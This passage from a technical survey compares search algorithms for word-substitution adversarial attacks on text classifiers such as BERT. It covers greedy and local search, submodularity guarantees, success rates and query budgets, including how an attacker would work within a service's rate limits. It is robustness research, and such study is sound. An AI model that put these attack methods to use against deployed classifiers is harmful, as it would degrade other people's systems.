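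Similar comparisons have been useful in other fields. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied systems in which a language model repeatedly revises programs to improve them. With $20 of model use per problem, independent samples from a language model matched or beat one such system, ShinkaEvolve, on four of nine mathematical problems. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one problem so that the programs searched a larger class of functions, independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve both improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482, where lower is better. However, a language model's samples are far better informed than random synonyms, so their success is less surprising.

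Without a random baseline, it can be unclear what caused an improvement. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, used directions between word vectors to choose among about 100 candidates per word. Their attack stores the direction of the replacement that has lowered the victim model's confidence most so far. For the next word, it queries only the 30 or so candidates closest to that direction. Against BERT on IMDB, this reduced TextFooler's average number of queries from 1,134 to 829 and lowered the model's accuracy after the attack from 13.6% to 11.2%. But querying 30 candidates instead of 100 would save queries however the attacker chose them. Li and Yang did not test 30 candidates picked at random, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from the direction.

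## Theoretical guarantees and local search in 26 attack settings

A search algorithm can be judged against random baselines, or by a proof that it always reaches some fraction of the best possible score. Optimization theory provides such proofs for greedy search and for local search, which, unlike greedy search, can undo earlier replacements. The proofs depend on conditions that text classifiers rarely meet.

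### Attacks as a choice of a set

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, describe an attack as the choice of a set. Let Bᵢ be the candidates for word i, and let V be all the candidates for all the words. The attacker picks a set S from V to

maximize f(S), subject to |S ∩ Bᵢ| ≤ 1 for every word i,

where f(S) is the score of the text with those replacements. Words with no candidate in S stay as they are. In the earlier example of 20 words with five candidates each, V has 100 members in 20 groups, and the attacker can take at most one from each group. Mathematicians call this limit a partition matroid.

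Finding the best attack text is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the text. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* using the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. They construct a text in which each word adds one number from the list to a total if it stays and zero if the attacker replaces it. The model's output depends on how close the total is to the target, so an algorithm that always found the best text would also solve subset sum.

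This result covers the worst case. A real classifier may be much easier to attack, and an attacker only needs a text that changes the label, not the one with the highest score.

### Diminishing returns

Guarantees for simple algorithms usually require f to have two properties. It is monotone if adding a replacement never lowers the score. It is submodular if a replacement never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. Formally, for every X ⊆ Y and every candidate e outside Y,

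f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y).

The table gives made-up scores for two pairs of replacements, A and B.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Neither property | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the top row, B adds 0.15 alone and 0.10 after A, so the returns diminish. The bottom row shows the pair that TextFooler missed in an earlier example. Here A alone lowers the score, so f is not monotone. B adds 0.20 alone but 0.52 after A, so f is not submodular either.

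If f is submodular, a combination of replacements can never add more than the sum of their separate gains. So if no single replacement helps, no combination does either, and a search that checks one replacement at a time can't miss a pair that helps only when combined.

### Guarantees for greedy search

The best-known guarantee is for an attacker who can make at most k replacements. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) prove it in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* for a monotone submodular f with f(∅) = 0. The best set has at most k members, and by submodularity their separate gains add up to at least the gap between the current score and the best possible one. So at least one member would close at least 1/k of the gap, and greedy search picks a replacement that does at least as well. After k rounds, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is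 less than 1/e, or about 0.37. Greedy search therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score.

The proof fails when each word can change only once, because the replacement that would close the gap may belong to a word that the attacker has already changed. Suppose word 1 has candidates a and b, and word 2 has only c. On its own, a adds 0.41, while b and c add 0.40 each. Together, b and c add 0.80, but c adds nothing after a because the two affect the classifier in the same way. Greedy search takes a and can't improve on 0.41, about half of the best score. If it could make any two replacements, it would add b next and reach 0.81.

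For this kind of limit, the guarantee for greedy search is 1/2. Filmus and Ward (2012) state the same figure in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*. Liu and colleagues cite 1 − 1/e for greedy search on the one-per-word problem, but that constant applies when the only limit is on total changes.

Other algorithms do reach 1 − 1/e with one choice per group. Filmus and Ward's algorithm uses an auxiliary function that favors sets that would still score well without some of their members. But even the faster of their two variants runs in time that grows with r⁴n, where r is the number of groups and n the number of candidates. For 20 words and 100 candidates, that is 16 million.

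The 1/2 guarantee does not favor greedy search over word importance ranking. *Online Submodular Maximization* (Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) studies an algorithm that visits the groups one at a time and takes the best candidate from each, as an importance ranking does with words. For a monotone submodular f, any fixed order gives the same guarantee of 1/2. A random order gives at least 0.5096 on average, but no more than 0.576 in a case constructed in the paper.

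Random order thus has a slightly better theoretical guarantee than greedy search, although greedy search succeeded far more often on MR with HowNet candidates in the 2020 benchmark. A worst-case guarantee is weak evidence of which algorithm will do better on ordinary texts.

The guarantee may also be too weak to ensure that the label changes. If the score starts at 0.01 instead of zero, greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least half the possible increase. With two classes, half the increase takes the score past 0.5 only if the best text scores more than 0.99. If the guarantee were 1 − 1/e, the best text would need to score more than about 0.79.

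### Submodular text classifiers

Lei and colleagues define S as a set of word positions instead of replacements, and f(S) as the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only words at those positions. This f is monotone because adding positions to S still allows every text that was allowed before. Their attacker may change at most m words, so 1 − 1/e is the right constant if f is submodular.

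However, f(S) can take many queries to compute. With four positions, each with five candidates plus the original word, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations to compare. Ordinary greedy search avoids this by keeping the earlier replacements fixed, but then it no longer computes the f in the theorem.

Lei and colleagues state that f is submodular for two simplified networks.

- **A convolutional network.** Each filter computes a number for every window of words, and the network keeps the highest number from each filter and adds them with non-negative weights. The windows must not overlap, there is no softmax or dropout, and no candidate may lower any filter's value.
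- **A recurrent network with one hidden unit.** Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave. ReLU is convex instead, and the sigmoid and tanh functions are concave only for positive inputs.

The theorem about the convolutional network needs another condition, because it can fail when a word has more than one candidate. For example, suppose a network has three filters that all start at 0, and its output is their sum. Word 1 has two candidates, A and B. Candidate A raises filters 1 and 2 to 1, and candidate B raises only filter 3 to 1. The only candidate for word 2 raises filter 1 to 1, and the only candidate for word 3 raises filter 2 to 1.

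| Positions the attacker may change | Best output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |

Adding position 3 to position 1 gains nothing, but adding it to positions 1 and 2 gains 1, because the attacker can then switch word 1 from A to B. The returns increase, so f is not submodular. The published proof does not account for such switches. It equates the difference between two maxima with the largest gain from adding a replacement to a fixed choice.

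A weaker guarantee still holds if the members of S are individual candidates, as in Liu and colleagues' version. This network's output is then monotone and submodular, so ordinary greedy search always reaches at least half of the best score. The recurrent network doesn't have this problem, because with a single hidden unit the same candidate for a word is always best.

Lei and colleagues tested their attack on classifiers more complex than either network. They used a convolutional network with three-word windows and an LSTM with 512 hidden units. Their search picks the five words with the largest gradients and tries the combinations of their candidates, so it can find pairs that a search that changes one word at a time misses. Against the convolutional network on Yelp, with up to 20% of words changed, it succeeded on 55.9% of reviews, compared with 45.0% for a greedy search with the same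 candidates. On news articles the figures were 45.4% and 28.4%.

The joint search may not fully explain the result. Lei and colleagues left 5% dropout on during the attack, which made the victim model's output noisy, and they suggest that the effect of a single replacement was hard to distinguish from this noise. The method also needs gradients, so it isn't a black-box attack.

### The local search algorithm

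Liu and colleagues' algorithm can reverse its earlier choices. It starts from the original text and repeats four steps:

1. Insertion: try every candidate for every unchanged word.
2. Deletion: try putting back the original word at each changed position.
3. Exchange: try swapping each replacement for another candidate for the same word.
4. Move to the best of all these texts if it scores higher than the current one. Otherwise stop.

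Suppose the current text is "I like this movie", where "like" has replaced "love". An insertion could change "movie" to "film", a deletion would restore "love", and an exchange could change "like" to "favor". The attack ends as soon as the model assigns a text the label the attacker wants.

If s words have changed, insertion takes (W − s) × T queries, deletion takes s and exchange takes s × (T − 1). These add up to W × T, so every round of the 20-word example takes 100 queries. Three rounds take 300, only 15 more than greedy search, because local search also tests deleting or exchanging the words already changed.

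The published pseudocode allows a broader exchange, in which the attacker restores one word and replaces another in the same move. With three changed words, this would add 3 × 17 × 5 = 255 queries to a round. Liu and colleagues' bound of O(|V|) queries per round fits the narrower version, which is also enough for their proof when each word has at most one replacement.

To limit the number of rounds, Liu and colleagues suggest accepting a change only if it raises the score by at least a small amount ε. The score can't rise by more than 1 in total, so there are at most about 1/ε rounds, and the attack uses O(|V|/ε) queries. With ε = 0.01, the limit in the example is about 10,000 queries. But when the victim model gives the target class a probability near zero, the first useful replacements may raise it by only a few millionths, and a search with a large ε would reject them.

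The algorithm can still get stuck. In the example with candidates a, b and c, it takes a and stops at 0.41, because adding c gains nothing and replacing a with b lowers the score to 0.40. The replacement would raise the score only if the algorithm had first added c without any gain.

### The 1/3 and 1/2 guarantees

A text is a local optimum if no insertion, deletion or exchange raises its score. Liu and colleagues show that if f is submodular, a local optimum S and the best set C satisfy

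2f(S) + f(V∖S) ≥ f(C),

where V∖S contains every candidate that S leaves out. At least one of S and V∖S must then score a third or more of f(C). But V∖S usually contains several candidates for the same word, so it doesn't correspond to a text. Liu and colleagues give such sets a score of zero. If any word has more than two candidates, the second term then vanishes, which leaves f(S) ≥ f(C)/2.

This last step is flawed. Suppose a word has candidates a, b and c, and each scores 0.4 on its own. Adding b to {a} gives an impossible set, which scores 0, so the score falls by 0.4. Adding b to {a, c}, which is already impossible, leaves the score at 0. The gain is larger for the larger set, so f is not submodular. The 1/2 result needs impossible sets to score 0, but those zero scores break its assumption that f is submodular.

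Filmus and Ward also report the 1/2 guarantee for monotone f as a classical result for local search that changes one element at a time.

A general guarantee of 1/2 is more doubtful without monotonicity. Oveis Gharan and Vondrák (2010), in *Submodular Maximization by Simulated Annealing*, prove that no algorithm with a reasonable number of queries can guarantee 0.478 of the optimum for every non-negative submodular function under a matroid constraint. *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2026) strengthens the known limits. The hard cases in these proofs may not resemble text attacks, but anyone claiming this guarantee would have to explain why they don't apply.

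Even 1/3 would be a surprisingly good guarantee for such a simple method. *Non-monotone submodular maximization under matroid and knapsack constraints* (2009) uses similar delete and exchange moves, and its guarantee for a single matroid is just under 1/4, according to Filmus and Ward. Oveis Gharan and Vondrák reached 0.325 with simulated annealing, a more elaborate method.

### Only 1 of 300 objectives was submodular

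Liu and colleagues tested whether f is submodular in practice on 100 examples each from IMDB, SST-2 and AG's News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic. The victim model was BERT for IMDB, a bidirectional LSTM for SST-2 and a convolutional network for AG's News. Only one of the 300 examples, from SST-2, had a submodular objective.

One failure came from a movie review in which the attacker wanted BERT to predict "negative". Using "get" as a replacement raised the probability of that label from 0.00002432 to 0.00002724. With "cinema" already in the text, the same replacement raised it from 0.00002664 to 0.00003141. The second gain is larger by less than two millionths, which is enough to fail the test.

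Probabilities can fail in this way even if the replacements don't interact inside the model. Suppose a two-class model computes log-odds of −4 for the wrong class, and each of two replacements adds 2 to that value. The probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12 with one replacement and to 0.50 with both, so the second adds almost four times as much as the first. This helps explain why Lei and colleagues left the softmax out of their theorems.

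With two classes, greedy search makes the same choices whether it compares probabilities or log-odds. A guarantee could therefore hold for the log-odds in some cases where it fails for the probabilities. Switching to log-odds doesn't help in the BERT example, though. "Get" raised the probability by 12% on its own and by 18% after "cinema", and for probabilities this small, the log-odds also rise more after "cinema".

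Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformer models, such as BERT, may be approximately submodular, but they didn't measure this. Liu and colleagues' general theorem allows for violations of submodularity. Its submodularity index λ is zero for a submodular function and otherwise measures how much the joint gain of some replacements can exceed the sum of their separate gains. For the pair in the bottom row of the earlier table, that excess is 0.50 − (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.32.

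The bound quickly becomes useless as λ moves away from zero. Suppose V has 100 candidates, and the local optimum and the best set contain three replacements each, with none in common. The theorem then subtracts at least 288 times the size of λ from f(C). Because f(C) is at most 1, an excess of 0.0035 for a single pair anywhere in V is enough to cancel the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues calculated the bound for one SST-2 sentence by scoring every possible text. The bound was very close to 0.5, and local search did much better, almost reaching the best score. They infer that local search will almost surely succeed, but their calculation covers only one sentence, and an attacker can't compute the bound in advance without the exhaustive search that the algorithm is meant to avoid. Local search therefore has to be judged by how often it succeeds in experiments.

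### Local search in five existing attacks

Liu and colleagues replaced only the search algorithm in five published attacks and kept the candidates, constraints and goals. Four of the attacks are described earlier in this report. The fifth, Morpheus, changes word endings to attack question answering and machine translation. Its original search goes through the text in order and picks the best ending for each word.

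The experiment had 26 settings, each with its own victim model. Liu and colleagues attacked every test input of 10 to 100 words that the victim had classified correctly, for a total of 75,909 inputs across all settings. An attack counted as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words.

| Original search | Settings | Change in success rate with local search | Queries, relative to the original search |
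|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 6 | −0.6 to +1.9 points | 0.08 to 0.81 times |
| Genetic algorithm | 2 | +4.7 and +9.0 points | 0.29 and 0.04 times |
| PWWS | 4 | +2.8 to +8.3 points | 2.2 to 3.9 times |
| TextFooler's ranking | 6 | +4.7 to +14.4 points | 4.0 to 5.6 times |
| Morpheus's text order | 8 | +3.9 to +8.9 points | 1.5 to 1.9 times |

Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of the 26 settings. The exception was the particle swarm attack against BERT on IMDB, where particle swarm succeeded on 94.8% of reviews with 5,375 queries and local search succeeded on 94.2% with 4,332.

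Local search's advantage is clearest against the genetic algorithm. On IMDB, it raised the success rate from 94.6% to 99.3% and lowered the average number of queries from 2,257 to 665. On SNLI, it raised the success rate from 33.8% to 42.8% and lowered the number of queries from 2,989 to 128.

Local search's main advantage over the particle swarm was that it used fewer queries. Their success rates differed by less than half a point in four of the six settings. In one of these, BERT on SST-2, local search's win is uncertain because the main results give it 89.6% and the swarm 89.4%, but an appendix gives local search 88.9%. Liu and colleagues write that local search cut queries by an order of magnitude in six of the eight settings with population methods, but their own figures show a more than tenfold reduction in only two, and reductions of 1.2-fold to 9.2-fold in the others.

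The three simpler searches used fewer queries than local search but succeeded less often. TextFooler's ranking fooled BERT on 78.6% of MR sentences with 128 queries, and local search fooled it on 92.9% with 614. Since local search was allowed more queries, these results don't show which method is better for an attacker limited to 128.

### Re-examining words and revising replacements

Unlike an importance ranking, local search re-examines the words after every replacement and can undo or exchange earlier choices. Greedy search also re-examines the words but cannot revise its choices, so comparing it with local search shows how much the revisions add. Liu and colleagues ran greedy search in the six particle swarm settings.

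| Victim and dataset | Greedy search | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 99.8%, 2,103 | 99.9%, 2,220 |
| BERT, IMDB | 91.2%, 3,967 | 94.2%, 4,332 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 93.6%, 257 | 94.1%, 295 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 88.7%, 266 | 88.9%, 343 |
| BiLSTM, SNLI | 74.5%, 173 | 74.7%, 246 |
| BERT, SNLI | 75.8%, 174 | 76.4%, 233 |

The revisions added three points for BERT on IMDB and less than one point elsewhere. They may matter more with other candidates and constraints. But most of local search's 14-point lead over TextFooler's ranking on MR probably comes from re-examining the words, which produced most of the gain on MR with HowNet candidates in the 2020 benchmark.

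### Why the gaps are larger than in much of the benchmark

In the benchmark's word-vector space, the best algorithm beat deletion ranking by only 4.8 points against BERT on MR. Liu and colleagues probably found a larger gap mainly because they kept TextFooler's original, much looser settings, which left more adversarial examples for a better search to find. With HowNet candidates, the benchmark's gap was 28.8 points, so the gap Liu and colleagues found is large only compared with those in the stricter spaces.

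The choice of inputs also makes large differences between algorithms more likely. Liu and colleagues left out very short texts because some have no successful attack for any algorithm to find, and very long ones because almost any algorithm can attack them successfully.

The 25% limit allows only five changes in a 20-word sentence, so it penalizes wasted replacements, much as the benchmark's whole-text constraints did. Even among successful attacks on BERT with MR, those using TextFooler's ranking changed 10.0% of the words, while those using local search changed 8.6%.

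Local search is also exempt from the benchmark's rule against changing a word twice. This gives it more ways to reach the same set of possible texts, since each word still has the same candidates. Judging by the comparison with greedy search, the exemption accounts for only a small part of the difference.

The higher success rates may also include some texts whose original label no longer fits. Liu and colleagues asked three volunteers to judge 100 successful SST-2 examples from local search and 100 from the particle swarm, all made with HowNet candidates. The majority label matched the true one for 78% of the local search examples and 79% of the particle swarm examples, compared with 87% of the original texts. Liu and colleagues report no such check for the TextFooler settings, where local search gained the most. On MR with BERT, the texts from local search had a higher average perplexity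 than those from TextFooler's ranking (533 against 408), although local search also succeeded on more of the difficult sentences.

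## Success rate under a fixed query budget

Against BERT on MR, local search succeeded more often than TextFooler's ranking but used almost five times as many queries on average. To choose a search under a limit of 128 or 300 queries per sentence, an attacker needs to know each algorithm's success rate within that query budget, the largest number of queries allowed for one input. That rate can't be worked out from the averages.

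### Three ways to count queries

Most papers average query counts over successful attacks only. Belde and colleagues did so in 2025, citing earlier work as their reason. As in the 2020 benchmark, this makes an algorithm that also succeeds on hard inputs appear to need more queries than others, even if it uses no more on the easy ones.

Suppose two attacks run on the same 100 inputs. Attack A succeeds on 40 of them with 50 queries each and fails on the other 60 after 120 queries each. Attack B succeeds on the same 40 with 60 queries each and on another 40 with 200 each, then fails on the last 20 after 300 each.

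| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Average queries per success | 50 | 130 |
| All queries divided by successes | 230 | 205 |
| Success rate with a budget of 50 | 40% | 0% |
| Success rate with a budget of 100 | 40% | 40% |
| Success rate with a budget of 200 | 40% | 80% |

A looks much cheaper on the first measure. On the second B is cheaper, because A spends 7,200 of its 9,200 queries on inputs that it never breaks. If p is the success rate, and Q_s and Q_f are the average queries for a success and a failure, the second measure is

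Q_s + Q_f × (1 − p)/p.

*Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) uses the same ratio, called average runtime, to estimate the expected number of function evaluations a numerical optimizer needs to reach a target.

The second measure depends on when failed attacks stop. If the attacker cuts A off at 50 queries, A keeps all its successes and its queries per success fall from 230 to 125. Cutting B off at 200 queries lowers its figure only to 180, so A again uses fewer queries per success.

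The third measure, success rate as a function of the budget, avoids this problem because it shows the result for every cut-off. In the example, A leads from 50 to 59 queries, they tie from 60 to 199, and B leads from 200 onward. *COCO* (2016), a guide to assessing numerical optimizers, recommends showing such distributions alongside average runtimes.

Some papers average over every attacked text, including failures. Dividing that average by the success rate gives the second measure. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) compares PWWS with an attack based on Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to choose the next queries. Both attacks took their candidate words from WordNet and targeted BERT on AG's News.

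| Measure | PWWS | Bayesian attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 57.1% | 77.4% |
| Average queries over all attacked texts | 367 | 217 |
| All queries divided by successes | 643 | 280 |
| Average queries over texts that both broke | 311 | 154 |

The Bayesian attack does better on every measure, but the size of its advantage varies, with PWWS using 1.7 times as many queries on one measure and 2.3 times as many on another. The last row compares the two attacks on the same 262 texts, so neither has a higher query count because it broke harder texts. That row also leaves out the 101 texts that only the Bayesian attack broke.

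The Bayesian attack's 217 queries include some it makes after succeeding, to reduce the number of changed words. Without that step, it averaged 124 queries. An attacker who only wants a wrong label would not need the other 93.

### The cost of each extra success

The 2020 benchmark gives the first measure, so we can estimate how many more queries a higher success rate requires. Against BERT on Yelp with word vectors, the UNK ranking broke 332 of 1,000 reviews with an average of 187 queries per success, or about 62,000 in total. The particle swarm broke 472 with an average of 20,279, or about 9.57 million in total. The swarm therefore used 9.51 million more queries for 140 more successes, or about 68,000 per extra success. This is higher than the swarm's average because that average includes all 472 successes, most of which the ranking could probably have found with far fewer queries.

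The number of queries needed for each extra success also varies a great deal between the UNK ranking and the swarm. The next table lists these two algorithms and those in between, in order.

| Change of algorithm | Extra successes per 1,000 reviews | Queries per extra success |
|---|---|---|
| UNK ranking to PWWS | 21 | 1,400 |
| PWWS to greedy search | 42 | 5,400 |
| Greedy search to beam search, width 4 | 25 | 35,000 |
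| Beam search, width 4 to width 8 | 7 | 167,000 |
| Beam search, width 8 to particle swarm | 45 | 160,000 |

The first 63 extra successes required about 4,100 queries each. Greedy search achieves 45% of the swarm's gain over the ranking with less than 3% of the additional queries. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 yields the fewest extra successes per additional query in the table, although a difference of seven reviews is small enough to be uncertain.

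All these figures exclude queries on failed inputs, which Yoo and colleagues do not report. The UNK ranking failed on 668 reviews and the swarm on 528. If a failed attack used as many queries as an average successful one, the swarm would have made about 20.3 million queries, and each of its 140 extra successes would have required about 144,000. The true figure may well be higher, because a failed swarm search runs for all 20 rounds while a successful one can stop early.

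### The 2020 budget curves

Yoo and colleagues calculated success rates under budgets of up to 20,000 queries per input on Yelp and up to 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the importance rankings reach fairly high success rates with few queries. Greedy search and beam search overtake them at larger budgets, and the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm lag behind.

The curves cross because the algorithms need different numbers of queries before their first replacement and level off at different success rates. For a 157-word review, the average length on Yelp, with five candidates per word, deletion ranking uses 157 queries to order the words and then five for each word it replaces. Greedy search uses 785 queries before making its first replacement. With that many queries, deletion ranking could have replaced up to 125 words, so it has already broken most of the reviews it can break.

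Deletion ranking reaches the end of its list after 942 queries, so a larger budget can't help it. By then, greedy search has made one replacement. It needs 3,875 queries to make five, but it considers every remaining word in the review for each one. Greedy search typically changed about five words in the Yelp reviews it attacked successfully, so a budget of a few thousand queries is enough for many of those attacks.

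The population methods start slowly because their first populations use many queries. The genetic algorithm can use 300 queries on its first population, in which every text has only one changed word. Deletion ranking could have replaced 28 words with the same number of queries. The swarm's first population takes up to 785 queries.

Random order and gradient ranking, which use no queries to order words, have higher success rates than the UNK and deletion rankings at the smallest budgets. At larger budgets, the UNK and deletion rankings do better than random order, so using queries to order words is usually worthwhile.

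The exception is SNLI, where Yoo and colleagues found that ranking was not worth the queries it used and that other algorithms used their queries more efficiently. The averages for BERT suggest that whether ranking helps depends on the number of candidates. With word vectors, greedy search needed 7 queries per success and the UNK ranking 22, so greedy search had often finished before the ranking was complete. With WordNet, greedy search needed 19 and the UNK ranking 30. With HowNet, which supplies many more candidates, greedy search needed 77 and the UNK ranking only 47.

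### Newer results at fixed budgets

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat these curves for beam search and the population methods. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong et al., 2026) reports results at three query budgets per dataset for TextFooler and for TextBugger, which mixes word replacements with small spelling changes. Both attacks rank the words first and have access to the victim model's scores. Guo and colleagues chose the budgets around TextFooler's average number of queries. The table gives the success rates against BERT.

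| Dataset and budgets | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| MR: 50, 100, 150 | 13.7%, 51.9%, 73.2% | 32.6%, 58.9%, 63.3% |
| AG's News: 100, 200, 300 | 16.1%, 36.2%, 55.9% | 23.9%, 45.6%, 56.8% |
| Yelp: 200, 400, 600 | 32.2%, 63.0%, 80.1% | 38.4%, 63.2%, 76.4% |
| IMDB: 400, 700, 1,000 | 40.3%, 66.0%, 75.0% | 44.8%, 69.8%, 76.1% |

On MR, TextBugger's success rate is 19 points higher than TextFooler's at 50 queries but 10 points lower at 150, so a study using only one of these budgets would miss the reversal. TextFooler's slow start makes sense because ranking the words in a 20-word sentence leaves only 30 of its 50 queries for testing replacements, and a single word can have up to 50 candidates. However, TextBugger's spelling changes give it a different search space, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search algorithm.

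An attack's average query count is a poor guide to the budget it needs. TextFooler averaged 406 queries on Yelp, but its success rate was 63.0% with a budget of 400 queries and 17 points higher with a budget of 600.

For label-only attacks, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, plot success rates at five budgets from 100 to 900 queries.

### Low-, medium- and high-budget attacks under shared constraints

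Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) ran nine attacks in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* and grouped them by query budget. All nine had to satisfy the same checks on contradiction, similarity in meaning, grammar and length. The groups are based on how many queries the attacks tend to use, not on an enforced limit, so each attack has a single success rate instead of a curve of success rate against query budget.

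The datasets were Rotten Tomatoes (also called MR) and Financial PhraseBank, which contains sentences from financial news. The candidate words came either from a language model that fills in a blank or from counter-fitted word vectors. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Budget group | Candidates per word | Search | Rotten Tomatoes | Financial PhraseBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
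| Low | Language model, 5 | Beam search, width 2 | 39.6%, 42 | 39.0%, 58 |
| Low | Word vectors, 50 | Deletion ranking | 67.7%, 52 | 50.9%, 72 |
| Low | Language model, 50 | Deletion ranking | 65.2%, 53 | 60.4%, 76 |
| Medium | Language model, 25 | Beam search, width 5 | 69.4%, 282 | 69.2%, 290 |
| Medium | Word vectors, 25 | Beam search, width 5 | 79.4%, 327 | 64.8%, 498 |
| Medium | Language model, 25 | Genetic algorithm | 69.1%, 425 | 69.2%, 463 |
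| High | Language model, 50 | Beam search, width 10 | 77.2%, 790 | 75.5%, 697 |
| High | Word vectors, 50 | Genetic algorithm | 86.9%, 512 | 76.1%, 860 |
| High | Language model, 25, plus insertions and deletions | Beam search, width 5 | 93.9%, 976 | 91.2%, 1,331 |

Few of these rows differ only in the search algorithm. The cleanest comparison is between beam search and the genetic algorithm, both with 25 candidates from the language model. Their success rates were almost the same on both datasets, but beam search used about a third fewer queries. With 50 candidates from the language model, switching from deletion ranking to beam search raised the success rate by 12 points on Rotten Tomatoes, using about 15 times as many queries, and by 15 points on Financial PhraseBank, using about 9 times as many.

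The largest gain came mainly from allowing more types of edits rather than from the search algorithm. When beam search with a width of 5 could also insert and delete words, its success rate on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 69.4% to 93.9%, with the extra queries used to explore the larger search space. In a blind evaluation, annotators judged that only about half of this attack's examples on Financial PhraseBank had kept their original label, so many of the additional successes may not be valid.

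Roth and colleagues compared these attacks with a language model they trained to rewrite whole sentences. The model generated 48 rewritings of each input and tested them all. It succeeded on 85.5% of Rotten Tomatoes inputs and 88.1% of Financial PhraseBank inputs. Deletion ranking used about the same number of queries on Rotten Tomatoes and succeeded on at most 67.7% of inputs.

The 48 queries don't include those used in training, when the rewriting model learned from the victim model's scores. One pass over the 2,972 Rotten Tomatoes training sentences takes up to 2,972 queries, and checking progress on 367 validation sentences takes up to 17,616 more. A single pass therefore adds up to about 57 queries for each of the 359 test inputs, and training could run for up to 100 passes. Training adds few queries per input for an attacker with many thousands of inputs, but many for one with a few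 hundred.

### Costs that query counts leave out

A query count covers only calls to the victim model. The attack also has to find candidate words, check constraints and select the next query, and any of these steps can take longer than the queries.

Singh and colleagues measured both queries and running time for GAversary, BAE and A2T on MR.

| Attack | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
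| GAversary | 92 queries, 66 seconds | 133 queries, 1,547 seconds |
| BAE | 59 queries, 666 seconds | 63 queries, 1,484 seconds |
| A2T | 16 queries, 117 seconds | 18 queries, 400 seconds |

Against the small convolutional network, GAversary made the most queries but finished first. BAE took ten times as long, probably because it runs its own BERT model to propose replacements. Against BERT, where each query takes more computation, GAversary was the slowest of the three. The number of queries is a good measure of running time only if the victim model accounts for most of the computation.

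Constraint checks can be a large part of an attack's computation beyond its queries. Guo and colleagues propose an attack that scores each candidate text with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a grammar checker and the language model GPT-2 before deciding whether to query it. A candidate rejected at this stage uses no queries but still takes three checks. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* reviews tests of numerical optimizers in which constraint evaluations count towards an algorithm's runtime, but papers on text attacks normally leave them out.

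An attacker can also get feedback from a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim, instead of querying the victim itself. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which studies attacks on detectors of machine-generated text, classes one version of its attack as zero-query because its feedback comes from a surrogate. The attacker still has to obtain and run the surrogate, but the query count excludes calls to it.

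The Bayesian attack fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, to the results of earlier queries. With the standard method, fitting time grows with the cube of the number of results, so ten times as many results take a thousand times as long to fit. Lee and colleagues avoid most of this growth by dividing the text into blocks and fitting the model to a limited sample of the results for each block.

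Batching can change the comparison as well. A processor can run a classifier on many texts at once, but only if the attacker knows all of them in advance. In the earlier 20-word example, greedy search makes 285 queries in three rounds, and it can send each round as one batch of up to 100 texts. Deletion ranking makes only 35 queries, but it needs four batches, one for the ranking and one for each replacement. If a batch of 100 takes little longer than a batch of five, greedy search could finish first even though it makes about eight times as many queries.

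Batching usually puts the attacker at a disadvantage because they can't use one query's result to choose the next query in the same batch. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing batches of texts that differ from one another. Against BERT on AG's News, this version succeeded on 77.4% of texts with 124 queries, compared with 76.1% and 126 queries when the attack chose one text at a time. Simply batching the most promising texts did slightly worse, succeeding on 75.9% with 133 queries.

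For these reasons, benchmarks of numerical optimizers often record time separately. A companion paper on the same benchmarking platform, also titled *COCO* (2016), counts function evaluations in its main results because these counts are comparable across machines. It measures computing time in an additional experiment. Counting queries in the main results and measuring time separately would also suit text attacks.

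### Choosing a budget

An attacker who uses someone else's service has to consider rate limits as well as cost and the risk of detection, so the relevant result is the success rate at the query budget the service allows. At one query per second, the UNK ranking's average of 187 queries on a Yelp review takes about three minutes, while the swarm's 20,279 take more than five and a half hours. Constraint checks and surrogates run on the attacker's own machine, so under a strict rate limit it can be worth doing a lot of local computation to save a single query.

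In adversarial training, the developer owns the victim model and can send it large batches. The constraint is total computing time, and the developer may need new examples repeatedly as the model changes. The developer doesn't have to break any particular input and can abandon difficult ones. In the invented example, attack A with a limit of 50 queries uses the fewest queries per success, 125, even though B breaks twice as many inputs. A low limit restricts the training data to inputs that are easy to break, so the developer may want to use some of the budget on harder ones.

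A robustness test needs a larger budget. In the same example, attack A would leave 60 inputs unbroken with a limit of 50 queries, but 40 of those are vulnerable, since attack B would break them with a limit of 200.

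## Cutting the queries spent on choosing words

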